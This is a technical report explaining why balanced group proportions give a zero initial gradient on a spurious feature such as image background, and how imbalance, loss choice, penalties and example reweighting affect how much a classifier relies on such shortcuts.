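# Why balanced training data gives zero initial gradient on a spurious feature, and how imbalance restores it

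## Spurious features, groups and the first step of training

In machine learning, a spurious feature is a part of the input that correlates with the correct label in the training data but does not determine it. The usual example is a program that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Most ducks in the training data have water behind them and most woodpeckers have trees, so the program can classify most of its training pictures correctly from the background alone. A program that relies on the background then misclassifies a duck photographed among trees. Researchers also call such a feature a shortcut, and reliance on it shortcut learning.

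How much a program learns to rely on the background depends partly on how many training pictures break the pattern. At the very start of training, this dependence is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Birds, backgrounds and groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the bird example into a standard test. They placed birds from an existing photo collection on new backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. The resulting dataset, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training images, of which only 56 (just over 1%) show a waterbird on land.

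The program should learn to predict each image's label y, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is the spurious feature s, which is +1 for water and −1 for land.

Papers define core and spurious features differently. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) calls a feature spurious if, during training, it carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but after deployment it carries none. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines shortcuts as features that are easy to learn but ultimately misleading. This report follows *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), where the core feature predicts the label completely and the spurious feature is only correlated with it. If the bird determines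 the label, the background adds no information even in training, so the first definition would not count it as spurious. Missing information therefore can't explain why a program would still rely on the background, and the reason must lie in how training proceeds.

The majority group contains the examples whose background agrees with the label (y = s), which are waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The minority group contains those whose background disagrees with the label (y = −s). The majority fraction, α, is the share of training examples in the majority group, and the data is balanced when α = 1/2. The imbalance is 2α − 1, the majority share minus the minority share. For example, a set of 100 pictures with 95 in the majority group has α = 0.95 and an imbalance of 0.9. Balance here means only that the two groups are the same size; the four combinations of bird and background may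 still differ in size.

Average accuracy hides what happens to the minority group. A program that looked only at the background would score 95% on those 100 pictures while getting every minority picture wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and spurious feature, which is zero for this program. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar result for classifiers with ordinary training. Their worst-group accuracy was nearly 0% and their average over the groups was about 50%, which means they were nearly perfect on the majority groups and failed almost completely on the minority ones. The drops were steepest where the shortcut was simple, such as the brightness of the background. Sagawa and colleagues found a milder case on Waterbirds, where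 a standard network scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group.

### The loss and the pull of one example

A classifier of this kind computes a single output, f, from the image. A positive f means "waterbird" and a negative f means "landbird". The sigmoid function, σ(f) = 1/(1 + exp(−f)), converts f into a probability that the label y is +1, so f = 0 corresponds to 50%. The margin, yf, is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label.

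Training needs a measure of how bad an output is. The logistic loss is

log(1 + exp(−yf)),

with the natural logarithm. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A large positive margin brings it close to zero. A large negative margin makes it grow roughly in proportion to the size of the error.

The slope of the loss matters more here than its height. Minus the derivative of the loss with respect to f is

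y · σ(−yf) = y / (1 + exp(yf)).

This is the pull of an example on its own output. It always has the same sign as the label, so every example pulls its output toward the right answer. Its strength is σ(−yf), the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer.

| Margin yf | Probability of the right label | Loss | Strength of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
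| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Suppose the output is zero for every image. Then every margin is zero, so every example has a loss of log 2, about 0.693, and pulls its output toward its label with the same strength, 1/2. This strength is the same for a duck on a lake and a duck in a wood, and for every other combination of label and background, whether common or rare.

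Any loss that depends only on the margin, not just the logistic loss, gives every example the same pull at margin zero, because it has a single slope there. The size of that pull depends on the loss. For instance, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use twice the logistic loss in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, so their pull at zero is 1.

### Gradient descent and initialisation

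The output depends on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss L over the training examples. The gradient is the list of derivatives of L, one for each weight, and each step moves every weight a little way against its own derivative:

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. By the chain rule, the push on a weight is an average over the n training examples of a product of two factors:

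−∂L/∂w = (1/n) · Σ (pull on the output of example i) × (change in that output per unit change in w).

The first factor is y · σ(−yf) from above. The second depends on the input and on the architecture. When all outputs are zero, the first factor is +1/2 for every waterbird and −1/2 for every landbird, so confidence plays no part in the sum. What remains is which inputs go with which labels, and how many examples there are of each kind. This is why group proportions have such a direct effect on the first step. (Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, which takes the average over a small random batch at each step. The proportions in a batch then scatter around those of the whole dataset.)

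Initialisation is the choice of weights before the first step. A linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, can start with all its weights at zero, which makes its outputs exactly zero. A neural network cannot start this way. *Fitting and initializing neural networks*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, explains that hidden units with the same starting weights compute the same function and get the same gradient, so they stay identical. The notes recommend small random weights instead. With a suitable scale, the outputs then start near zero, though seldom exactly at zero, and practitioners check this to catch errors. In a laboratory exercise at the Czech Technical University in Prague, students check that the starting loss is about −log(1/number of classes), which is log 2 for two classes.

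The pulls are exactly equal in a linear model that starts at zero. For a network with random starting weights, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* that if the starting output for an example has a distribution symmetric about zero, the expected pull toward the label is exactly 1/2. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the pulls at outputs z and −z average to 1/2, and symmetry makes the two outputs equally likely. In any particular network the pulls are only approximately equal, and they get closer to equal as the starting outputs get closer to zero. For example, if an image starts with an output of 0.1, the pull has strength 0.475 if it shows a waterbird and 0.525 if it shows a landbird.

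Examples that pull equally hard on the outputs can still push a weight differently. Suppose a weight raises the output on water backgrounds and lowers it on land. Majority examples push that weight up and minority examples push it down, so with equal strengths the net push would seem to depend on how many examples each group has. The questions are when exactly these pushes cancel along the spurious feature, and what follows when they do not. The second question is harder. A small surplus of majority examples leaves a net push toward the shortcut in the first step, but the pulls stop being equal as soon as the outputs leave zero, and it is not obvious that the first push should still matter a thousand steps later.

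### Why the start matters

Gradient starvation is one reason to think that it does. When a model learns a feature early, the loss falls on the examples that feature helps predict, which leaves a smaller gradient for learning other features from them.

The table above is enough to calculate the effect. Take the 100 pictures with α = 0.95 and suppose the model has learned only the background, so that majority pictures have a margin of 2 and minority pictures a margin of −2. The core feature agrees with the label in every picture, so all 100 pulls favour it. At the start they added up to 100 × 0.5 = 50. Now the 95 majority pictures contribute 95 × 0.119, about 11.3, and the 5 minority pictures contribute 5 × 0.881, about 4.4. The total is under 16, so learning the background has removed more than two thirds of the signal for the bird.

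Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the effect in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. Under strong simplifying assumptions, they analysed a small network learning a class in which every example contains one feature and only some contain a second. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one is enough to identify it. If a tenth of the examples contain the second feature, then when the network reaches 99.99% confidence from the first feature alone, its confidence from the second alone is at most 72%. They also trained a network on photographs in which they had brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. Every training picture still showed whiskers and ears, but brightness always matched the label, so the training set contained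 no minority group and nothing in it penalised relying on brightness.

Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea into a theory in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained model's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a linearised network with two coupled features of unequal strength, trained with cross-entropy loss (the general form of the logistic loss) and a penalty on large weights. The theorem describes the end of training, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the paper does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking during training. Starvation can also be useful. When the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data as in training, ignoring the weaker ones can protect a model from overfitting, which means fitting accidental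 patterns in the training set.

Later work suggests that the effect is less permanent than its name implies. Qiu and colleagues found that a simpler or more strongly correlated shortcut slows the learning of the core feature, sometimes drastically. But with a steady supply of fresh examples, their networks eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, even at α = 0.99. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the minority group is vanishingly small, the shortcut still dominates after as much training as the core feature would need on its own. In their simulations with a larger minority, the core feature emerges later.

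In the example above, the pull of each minority picture rose from 0.5 to 0.88 while that of each majority picture fell to 0.12, so each picture that contradicts the shortcut counted about seven times as much as each one that fits it. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, suggest that this shift can help a sufficiently capable model find the true rule, and some of their small transformers did worst on balanced data. An early push toward the shortcut can therefore have a large effect on what the model learns, whether helpful or harmful.

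## A linear classifier with one core and one spurious input

The pushes of the majority and minority groups are easiest to compare in a model with two inputs and two weights. The core input c equals the label y in every example, and the spurious input is the background s. The output is

f = w_c·c + w_s·s,

and both weights start at zero. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, chose this model because the task is so easy. The core input alone separates the classes perfectly, so nothing forces the classifier to use the background.

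### The first step

Raising w_s by one unit changes an example's output by s, so the push on w_s is the average of the pull y·σ(−yf) times s. Writing E for the average,

−∂L/∂w_s = E[y·σ(−yf)·s].

At zero weights every output is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so

−∂L/∂w_s = (1/2)·E[ys].

The product ys is +1 for every majority example and −1 for every minority example. Its average is therefore α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1, and the derivative of the loss along w_s is

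∂L/∂w_s = −(1/2)·E[ys] = −(2α − 1)/2.

The initial push on the spurious weight is the negative of this gradient, which is half the imbalance. The same calculation for the core weight gives a push of (1/2)·E[yc], which is 1/2 because yc = 1 in every example.

| Majority fraction α | Imbalance 2α − 1 | Initial push on w_s | Initial push on w_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
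| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

The size of the initial gradient on the spurious weight is proportional to the imbalance, so even a slight imbalance makes it nonzero. In a set of 100 pictures, moving one picture from the minority to the majority adds 0.01 to the gradient's size. Nagarajan and colleagues mostly use the exponential loss, exp(−yf), whose slope at zero has size 1 instead of 1/2, so their initial gradients are twice as large.

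In this table the core push is always the larger one. That depends on the two inputs having the same size. Suppose the spurious input is B·s instead of s. The push on w_s becomes B(2α − 1)/2, and after one step with learning rate η the background contributes

w_s·B·s = η·B²·(2α − 1)/2 · s

to the output. One factor of B comes from the gradient and the other from multiplying the new weight by the input. The core contributes η/2 · c, so the shortcut outweighs the core after one step whenever B²(2α − 1) > 1. With B = 10, a majority fraction just above 0.505 is enough.

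B can easily be large. If 100 pixels all carry the same background signal, each with its own weight, their combined effect on the output is the same as that of a single input with B = 10. Similar thresholds appear in neural networks. Fazla and Hashemi derive a condition of the same form for a wide network, and Qiu and colleagues note that their spurious feature has a larger gradient than the core feature only above a certain correlation. When the data are exactly balanced, the initial gradient on the spurious feature is zero for every B.

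### What has to balance

The initial gradient on the spurious feature is zero when E[ys] = 0. This condition neither implies nor follows from statistical independence between label and background.

If 80% of the pictures in a dataset show waterbirds and 70% have water backgrounds, then E[y] = 0.6 and E[s] = 0.4. If the two are independent, E[ys] = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the initial push on w_s is 0.12. Gradient descent therefore starts by raising w_s even though the background gives no information about the bird. This happens because most pictures have water and most show waterbirds, so raising w_s moves the output toward the correct label on most pictures.

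A bias does that job better. The bias b is a constant added to the output, and its natural starting value is the log-odds of the classes, log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or about 1.39. With the other weights at zero, every picture then starts with an 80% probability of being a waterbird. The pull is 0.2 on the output of each waterbird and −0.8 on that of each landbird, which is (y − E[y])/2 in both cases. The push on w_s becomes

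(1/2)·(E[ys] − E[y]·E[s]),

half the covariance of label and background. For two-valued variables this is zero exactly when they are independent.

The table compares the independent dataset with another that has the same shares of waterbirds and of water but equal majority and minority groups.

| | Independent | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 56% | 50% |
| Waterbird on land | 24% | 30% |
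| Landbird on water | 14% | 20% |
| Landbird on land | 6% | 0% |
| Majority fraction α | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Push on w_s with b = 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Push on w_s with b = log 4 | 0 | −0.12 |

In the second dataset every landbird stands on water, so a water background is evidence for a landbird. Because the group sizes are equal, the gradient on the background feature doesn't reflect this until the bias accounts for the class proportions. The two conditions are equivalent whenever the classes or the backgrounds split evenly, because then E[y]·E[s] = 0. A dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background satisfies both.

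*Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) also starts the last-layer bias at the log-odds of an assumed class share, but for a different reason. A zero bias gives every class a probability near 0.5, which makes the initial loss very large and can destabilise training. If the bias does start at zero, the initial push on it is E[y]/2, or 0.3 here. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) derives a version for many classes. Under its assumptions about the starting state, the initial gradient for a class with n examples is proportional to Kn − N, where K is the number of classes and N is the total number of examples, so it is zero when the class has exactly 1/K of the examples.

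Balancing one visible attribute may also leave another spurious feature correlated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted photographs of cats and dogs so that almost all were bluish and about 20 of 18,000 were greenish, with the tint independent of the animal. When they tested a deep network on only greenish pictures, its accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They trace the failure to the difference between the blue and green channels, which is a positive copy of the photograph in a bluish picture and a negative copy in a greenish one. This copy correlates with the label in nearly all the training data, even though the tint does not.

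### Why the cancellation can last

The calculation so far concerns a single point, where all weights are zero. A symmetry argument extends it to the rest of training. Suppose that swapping every background, water for land and land for water, leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. In other words, for each combination of label and core input, the two backgrounds are equally common. Write ℓ for the loss as a function of the margin. Then

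L(w_c, −w_s) = E[ℓ(y(w_c·c − w_s·s))] = E[ℓ(y(w_c·c + w_s·s))] = L(w_c, w_s).

The middle step replaces s with −s, which the symmetry allows. The loss is therefore an even function of w_s. Since it is also smooth, its slope with respect to w_s is zero at w_s = 0, whatever the value of w_c. If w_s starts at zero, its gradient stays zero however much gradient descent increases w_c.

Swapping the backgrounds turns majority examples into minority ones. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) derives the best linear classifier for each group alone, for core and spurious inputs with Gaussian noise and average sizes μ_c and μ_s. For the majority, the weights are proportional to μ_c on the core input and μ_s on the spurious input. For the minority, they are proportional to μ_c and −μ_s. Only the sign of the spurious weight differs, so the two groups' effects on that weight cancel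 when the groups count equally.

The point w_s = 0 is stable, not just a point of zero slope, because the logistic loss of a linear model is convex, and a convex even function has its minimum at zero. If a random initial weight or another disturbance moves w_s away from zero, gradient descent pushes it back. Near zero, the gradient's magnitude is σ(w_c)·σ(−w_c)·|w_s|, which is a quarter of |w_s| when w_c = 0 but only about 0.018 of it when w_c = 4. A disturbance that arrives late, or lasts until the core weight is large, therefore decays slowly.

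Ziyin (2023), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, proves a general form of the argument. If reflecting the weights leaves the loss unchanged, then at any point on the mirror the gradient has no component perpendicular to it, and training that reaches the mirror stays there. Yang and Ziyin (2025), in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics*, derive this result as a special case of a broader framework. The symmetries in these papers come from the network's architecture, so they hold for the loss on each example separately. Here the symmetry comes from the data and holds only for the average loss, so a batch with more majority than minority examples can push w_s off the mirror. Ziyin (2023) also notes that the symmetric points in neural networks are generally saddle points, so the stability of the linear case does not necessarily carry over. Hajjar and Chizat (2022),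 in *On the symmetries in the dynamics of wide two-layer neural networks*, prove a result closer to the present argument. They show that, for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent in infinitesimal steps preserves a class of symmetries shared by the target function and the input distribution.

The symmetry requires more than E[ys] = 0. Suppose the four combinations of bird and background are equally common, but the core input has the wrong sign in 20% of majority pictures and 5% of minority pictures. The first push on w_s is still zero because it depends only on y and s, while the push on w_c is 0.375. After one step with η = 1, pictures with a correct core input have a pull of 0.407, and those with a wrong one have a pull of 0.593. The majority has more pictures with a wrong core input, so its average pull is 0.444, compared with 0.417 for the minority. The push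 on w_s is now about 0.014 toward the shortcut.

Training on this data converges to w_c ≈ 2.17 and w_s ≈ 0.61. The background is useful to the classifier, at least on data like the training set, because the core input is correct 94% of the time when the two inputs agree and 83% when they disagree. If the minority were the noisier group, w_s would become negative.

### Imbalance by chance

A dataset drawn at random from a balanced population is rarely exactly balanced. Each product ys is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so it has a standard deviation of 1, and the average of n independent products has a standard deviation of 1/√n. For 10,000 examples this is 0.01, or 5,050 examples in one group and 4,950 in the other. The push is then about 0.005, a hundredth of the core push. For a batch of 100 examples, the typical imbalance is 0.1 and the push is 0.05.

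These numbers overstate the effect of batch imbalance, because it changes sign from step to step and mostly averages out. A chance imbalance in the dataset pushes in the same direction on every pass, so it has the same effect as a deliberate one. Even a small dataset imbalance can matter when the spurious input is large. With B = 10, an imbalance of 0.01 makes the spurious input's contribution equal to the core input's after the first step.

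Gradient descent follows an imbalance whether it is systematic or due to chance, but statistical tests can help tell the two apart. *Competency Problems* (2021) compares how strongly each word in a language dataset is associated with a label to how often the word occurs, and flags words whose association is too strong to be chance. By this logic, a majority fraction of 0.51 in 10,000 examples is borderline, at two standard deviations from balance.

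When a class has few examples, an irrelevant feature can appear to predict it by chance. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) considers a binary feature that is independent of the class and takes each value half the time. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of the rarer class is 2^(1−n). For 10 examples that is 1 in 512, so among 1,000 irrelevant features about two would look like perfect markers of the class. More examples of the common class help expose such features, but the paper finds diminishing returns because severe class imbalance causes its own problems.

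### Where the shortcut weight comes to rest

The initial push gives the direction and speed of the first step but not the distance w_s will travel. The simplest case is a classifier that can use only the background. With w_c held at zero, the push on w_s is

α·σ(−w_s) − (1 − α)·σ(w_s) = α − σ(w_s).

It starts at α − 1/2, which is again (2α − 1)/2, and shrinks as w_s grows. It reaches zero when σ(w_s) = α, so the resting value is

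w_s = log(α/(1 − α)).

The resting value is 0 at balance, 0.04 at α = 0.51, 0.20 at α = 0.55, 2.20 at α = 0.9 and 2.94 at α = 0.95. At this value, the classifier assigns probability α to the label associated with the background, which is how often that label is correct. For small imbalances, the resting value is about four times the initial push, so a slight imbalance leads to slight reliance on the background.

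Adding the core input changes the picture, because the core weight keeps growing. The exponential loss makes this case solvable. The push on w_s is then

exp(−w_c)·[α·exp(−w_s) − (1 − α)·exp(w_s)],

which is zero at w_s = (1/2)·log(α/(1 − α)), half the earlier value, whatever w_c is. The core weight affects only the speed, through the factor exp(−w_c). Nagarajan and colleagues solve the equations for gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. With both weights starting at zero, after training time t,

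w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2αt) and w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2(1 − α)t).

The first expression is the margin of every majority example, and the second is the margin of every minority example. The table follows from these two formulas.

| Time t | w_c at α = 0.95 | w_s at α = 0.95 | w_s/w_c at α = 0.95 | w_s/w_c at α = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
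| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 | 0.001 |

The shortcut weight rises quickly to its resting value of 1.47 and stays there. Its relative importance declines only because the core weight grows, and the core weight grows only with the logarithm of time. Going from a thousand units of training to a million roughly halves the ratio. The logistic loss behaves in the same way in the long run, since its pull is close to exp(−yf) once the margins are large. (The paper's bound for the logistic case prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down, but its own equations lead to the same resting value of half the log-odds.)

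The minority margin is positive at every t > 0, so the classifier labels every training picture correctly. Its reliance on the background shows up when the background changes. At t = 10 and α = 0.95, doubling the size of the spurious input lowers the minority margin from 0.69 to −0.46, so the classifier mislabels every minority picture. By t = 1,000, the same change causes no errors.

### Statistical and geometric skew

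Nagarajan and colleagues call the effect in the table statistical skew. Unequal group sizes make w_s grow early in training, and because the gradients shrink, undoing that growth takes extremely long. They prove a general version for tasks with many core inputs, provided those inputs have the same distribution in both groups. The shortcut's contribution relative to the core's then falls in proportion to 1/log t, multiplied by a factor that is zero at α = 1/2 and grows with α.

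They tested for the effect in neural networks with a control dataset in which every image appears in both groups, once with a spurious mark that matches its label and once with a mark that doesn't. They then copied the majority images until they outnumbered the minority ten to one, which changed the group proportions without adding new images. Networks trained on the skewed dataset were more vulnerable to changes in the mark at test time than those trained on the balanced one. This was true both for handwritten digits with an extra channel switched on or off and for small colour photographs with a coloured line.

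Copying also helps separate this effect from a second one, geometric skew. If a linear model can separate the data, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin classifier when run for long enough. Among the classifiers that give every example a margin of at least 1, this is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. It depends only on the hardest examples, not on how many copies of each there are. With c = y, it has w_c = 1 and w_s = 0 for every α below 1, because any use of the shortcut would reduce the margin on the minority examples.

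The result changes if the hardest majority example is harder than the hardest minority example. Suppose the core input has size 1 for the hardest majority example and size 2 for the hardest minority example. The core input alone still separates the classes, with w_c = 1 and w_s = 0. But w_c = 2/3 and w_s = 1/3 also give both examples a margin of exactly 1, and they reduce the sum of squares from 1 to 5/9. This is the max-margin solution, and it does not depend on the group sizes. So w_s ends up half as large as w_c even on a balanced dataset, where E[ys] = 0 and the initial gradient on w_s is zero.

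Such a difference is likely whenever one group has many more distinct examples, because a larger sample contains more hard cases. Nagarajan and colleagues confirmed on digits and photographs that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training points grows. They then bounded the max-margin w_s in terms of r, the norm of the smallest core weights that fit the minority alone divided by the norm of the smallest that fit the whole dataset. For a spurious input of size 1, and leaving out some small correction terms, w_s lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. It is therefore at least 0.5 when r is 1/16, and zero when r is 1. Copying minority pictures, or giving them more weight in the loss, can remove the initial push toward the shortcut but adds no new hard cases, so the difference in norms can still lead the classifier to use the shortcut.

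In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a core input that perfectly predicts the label, a shortcut with α = 0.9 and B = 10, and 298 inputs of pure noise. By the earlier formula, the shortcut contributes 80 times as much as the core after the first step. They tested the model on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It fitted the training data perfectly, but its test accuracy was below 40% and remained below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. Accuracy on new examples was about 90% in the majority group and about 30% in the minority group.

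More training did not help because of the noise inputs. With about 100 minority examples and 298 noise inputs, the model could fit each minority example through that example's noise, which took smaller weights than unlearning the shortcut. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core when the minority is below a tenth of the data, there are enough noise inputs for the size of the minority, and B is large enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In the version with two inputs, the model has no noise to fit minority examples with, so the core eventually outweighs the shortcut.

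### Squared error and ridge penalties

The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, so the groups can end up with very different margins. Puli and colleagues prove that, on their data, a linear model with fewer weights than examples must use only the core input if it gives every example the same positive margin. Training with squared error pushes the model towards equal margins, because for labels of ±1 the error (f − y)² equals (yf − 1)², which is smallest when the margin yf is 1.

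The initial push is no smaller under squared error. With the loss (f − y)²/2 it is 2α − 1 on the spurious weight and 1 on the core weight, the same ratio as before. What differs is the sequel. Writing ρ for the imbalance 2α − 1, gradient descent in infinitesimal steps gives

w_s(t) = (1/2)·[exp(−(1 − ρ)t) − exp(−(1 + ρ)t)].

At α = 0.95, the shortcut weight rises to 0.40 at t ≈ 1.6, then falls to 0.18 by t = 10 and below 0.004 by t = 50. The early rise has no lasting effect, but the weight decays more slowly when the minority is smaller because the decay rate, 1 − ρ, is twice the minority share.

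A penalty on large weights can make the reliance permanent. Ridge regression adds λ(w_c² + w_s²) to the average of (f − y)², and in the model with two inputs the solution is

w_s = λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

This is zero without a penalty or when the data are balanced, and close to zero when the penalty is very large, because all the weights shrink. Otherwise it is positive, because the penalty favours splitting the weight between two correlated inputs over putting it all on one. At α = 0.95 it is 0.04 for λ = 0.01 and 0.23 for λ = 0.1, and it peaks at 0.31 near λ = 0.44.

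Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, show the same pattern for many core and spurious inputs and noisy labels. They measure reliance by pairing each background with an unrelated core, such as a truck in front of a boat's background, and computing how the model's output varies with the background's original label. Without a penalty, and with enough data to determine the weights, reliance is zero on average over the label noise. It is also zero when core and spurious inputs are uncorrelated. Under conditions on the core inputs and the amount of data, they prove that the penalty λ with the lowest error on new data of the same kind lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rising. Tuning λ on ordinary test data therefore selects a model that uses the shortcut.

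The analysis also covers a model with a very wide layer of fixed random features, in which training adjusts only the output weights. Even with λ = 0, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a positive penalty, whose size depends on how nonlinear the features are. In the paper's example, the penalty is about 0.05 for tanh, and the model relies on the shortcut. For a nearly linear function, the penalty is about 0.005, and the reliance almost disappears.

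## Loss weights on individual examples

Changing the group proportions means adding or removing pictures. Weighting each picture's loss changes how much it counts without changing the dataset. The two methods are interchangeable for the first training step, but they can lead to different classifiers over a long training run.

### The effective majority fraction

Give example i a positive loss weight ω_i (not to be confused with w_c and w_s, the weights inside the model) and minimise the weighted average

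L = (1/W)·Σ ω_i·log(1 + exp(−y_i·f_i)),

where W is the sum of all the loss weights. When the model starts at zero, every example still pulls on its output with strength 1/2. The initial push on w_s is therefore

(1/2)·(W_maj − W_min)/W,

where W_maj and W_min are the total loss weights of the majority and minority groups. Define the effective majority fraction as α_eff = W_maj/W. The push is then (2α_eff − 1)/2, the earlier formula with α_eff in place of α. The push on the core weight stays at 1/2 whatever the loss weights, because yc = 1 in every example.

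The table shows a set of 950 majority pictures, each with weight 1, and 50 minority pictures.

| Weight on each minority picture | Total minority weight | α_eff | Initial push on w_s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.950 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.655 | 0.155 |
| 15 | 750 | 0.559 | 0.059 |
| 19 | 950 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 0.432 | −0.068 |

A weight of 19, the ratio of the group sizes, on each minority picture removes the push. A larger weight reverses it, so the first step teaches the model to associate water with landbirds. Weights can also create a push in a balanced set. With 500 pictures in each group, a weight of 1.1 on every majority picture produces a push of about 0.024.

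The derivative of the push with respect to one example's loss weight is (1 − α_eff)/W for a majority example and −α_eff/W for a minority example, so raising the weight increases the push in the first case and reduces it in the second. In the unweighted set of 1,000 pictures, these derivatives are 0.00005 and −0.00095, so changing a minority picture's weight has 19 times the effect of changing a majority picture's weight by the same amount. At balance, the two effects are equal in size.

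Weighting by class alone does not help if the majority fraction is the same in both classes. If 95% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds have matching backgrounds, α_eff remains 0.95 whatever weight the waterbirds get. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) instead weights each example by 1/p, where p is the share of training examples with the same combination of label and spurious feature. All four combinations then have the same total weight, so the initial gradient on the spurious feature is zero whether or not the model has a bias term.

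In the model with two inputs, ys and yc are each constant within a group, so loss weights and group proportions are interchangeable throughout training, not just at the first step. With the exponential loss and a minority weight of 15, w_s settles at 0.12, compared with 1.47 without the weight.

Real pictures in the same group differ, and their best weights may differ too. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) presents a method that learns a weight for each example from its effect on worst-group performance. In the training data for its best models, example weights varied widely within each group, and the total weight differed between groups. Good worst-group accuracy therefore does not require a zero initial gradient on the spurious feature.

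### Weights computed from the loss

Group weights require someone to label the background of every training picture. Some methods avoid this by computing each example's weight from its current loss. Such a rule cannot affect the first step, because when all outputs are zero, every loss is log 2, so every example gets the same weight and α_eff equals α.

The two groups' losses differ after one step. In the set with 950 majority and 50 minority pictures, a step with learning rate 1 gives w_c = 0.5 and w_s = 0.45. The margin is then 0.95 for majority pictures and 0.05 for minority pictures, with losses of 0.327 and 0.668. Weights proportional to the loss would make each minority picture count about twice as much as each majority picture, lowering α_eff from 0.95 to 0.90. The two groups' pulls also differ after the first step, so α_eff alone does not determine the push. With both effects included,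 the second push on w_s is 0.20 with these weights and 0.24 without them.

Fazla and Hashemi use loss-based weights for the opposite purpose, to deliberately train a biased model. They give each example the weight exp(−loss/median loss), which favours the easy examples. In the same set, this rule raises α_eff to 0.98 after one step. They use the biased model to measure how hard each picture's background is, separately from how hard its bird is.

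They need this separation because the loss early in training mostly reflects the background. For a wide network with a sufficiently strong shortcut, they prove that the loss at the average margin soon falls below log 2 for majority examples and rises above it for minority examples. A picture with a high loss is then likely to be in the minority group, but its loss is a poor measure of how hard the bird is to classify.

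Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, weights examples using both their losses and their group labels. At each step, it multiplies a group's weight by exp(ν × the group's average loss), where ν is a small constant, rescales the weights to sum to one, and divides each group's weight equally among its examples (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022, *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*). At the start, the losses are equal, so the update leaves the group weights unchanged. If those weights start equal, the initial gradient on the spurious feature is still zero, but because of the division by group size, not because of the losses.

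### Weighting, oversampling and subsampling

There are three common ways to balance the set of 950 majority and 50 minority pictures. Weighting multiplies the loss on each minority picture by 19. Oversampling shows the model each minority picture 19 times as often as each majority picture. Subsampling keeps only 50 of the majority pictures. The expected initial gradient on w_s is zero in all three cases.

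The push varies more between batches with weighting than with resampling, which draws examples at random and picks each group half the time. An, Ying and Zhu (2020) derive the variance under each method in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. In this example, their formulas give a variance 5.3 times as large with weighting as with resampling. In batches of 100, the standard deviation of the push is 0.11 with weighting and 0.05 with resampling.

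A weighted batch contains only about five minority pictures, each with a large weight, so small changes in their number matter. A batch with two gives a push of 0.16 toward the shortcut, and a batch with eight gives an equal push away from it.

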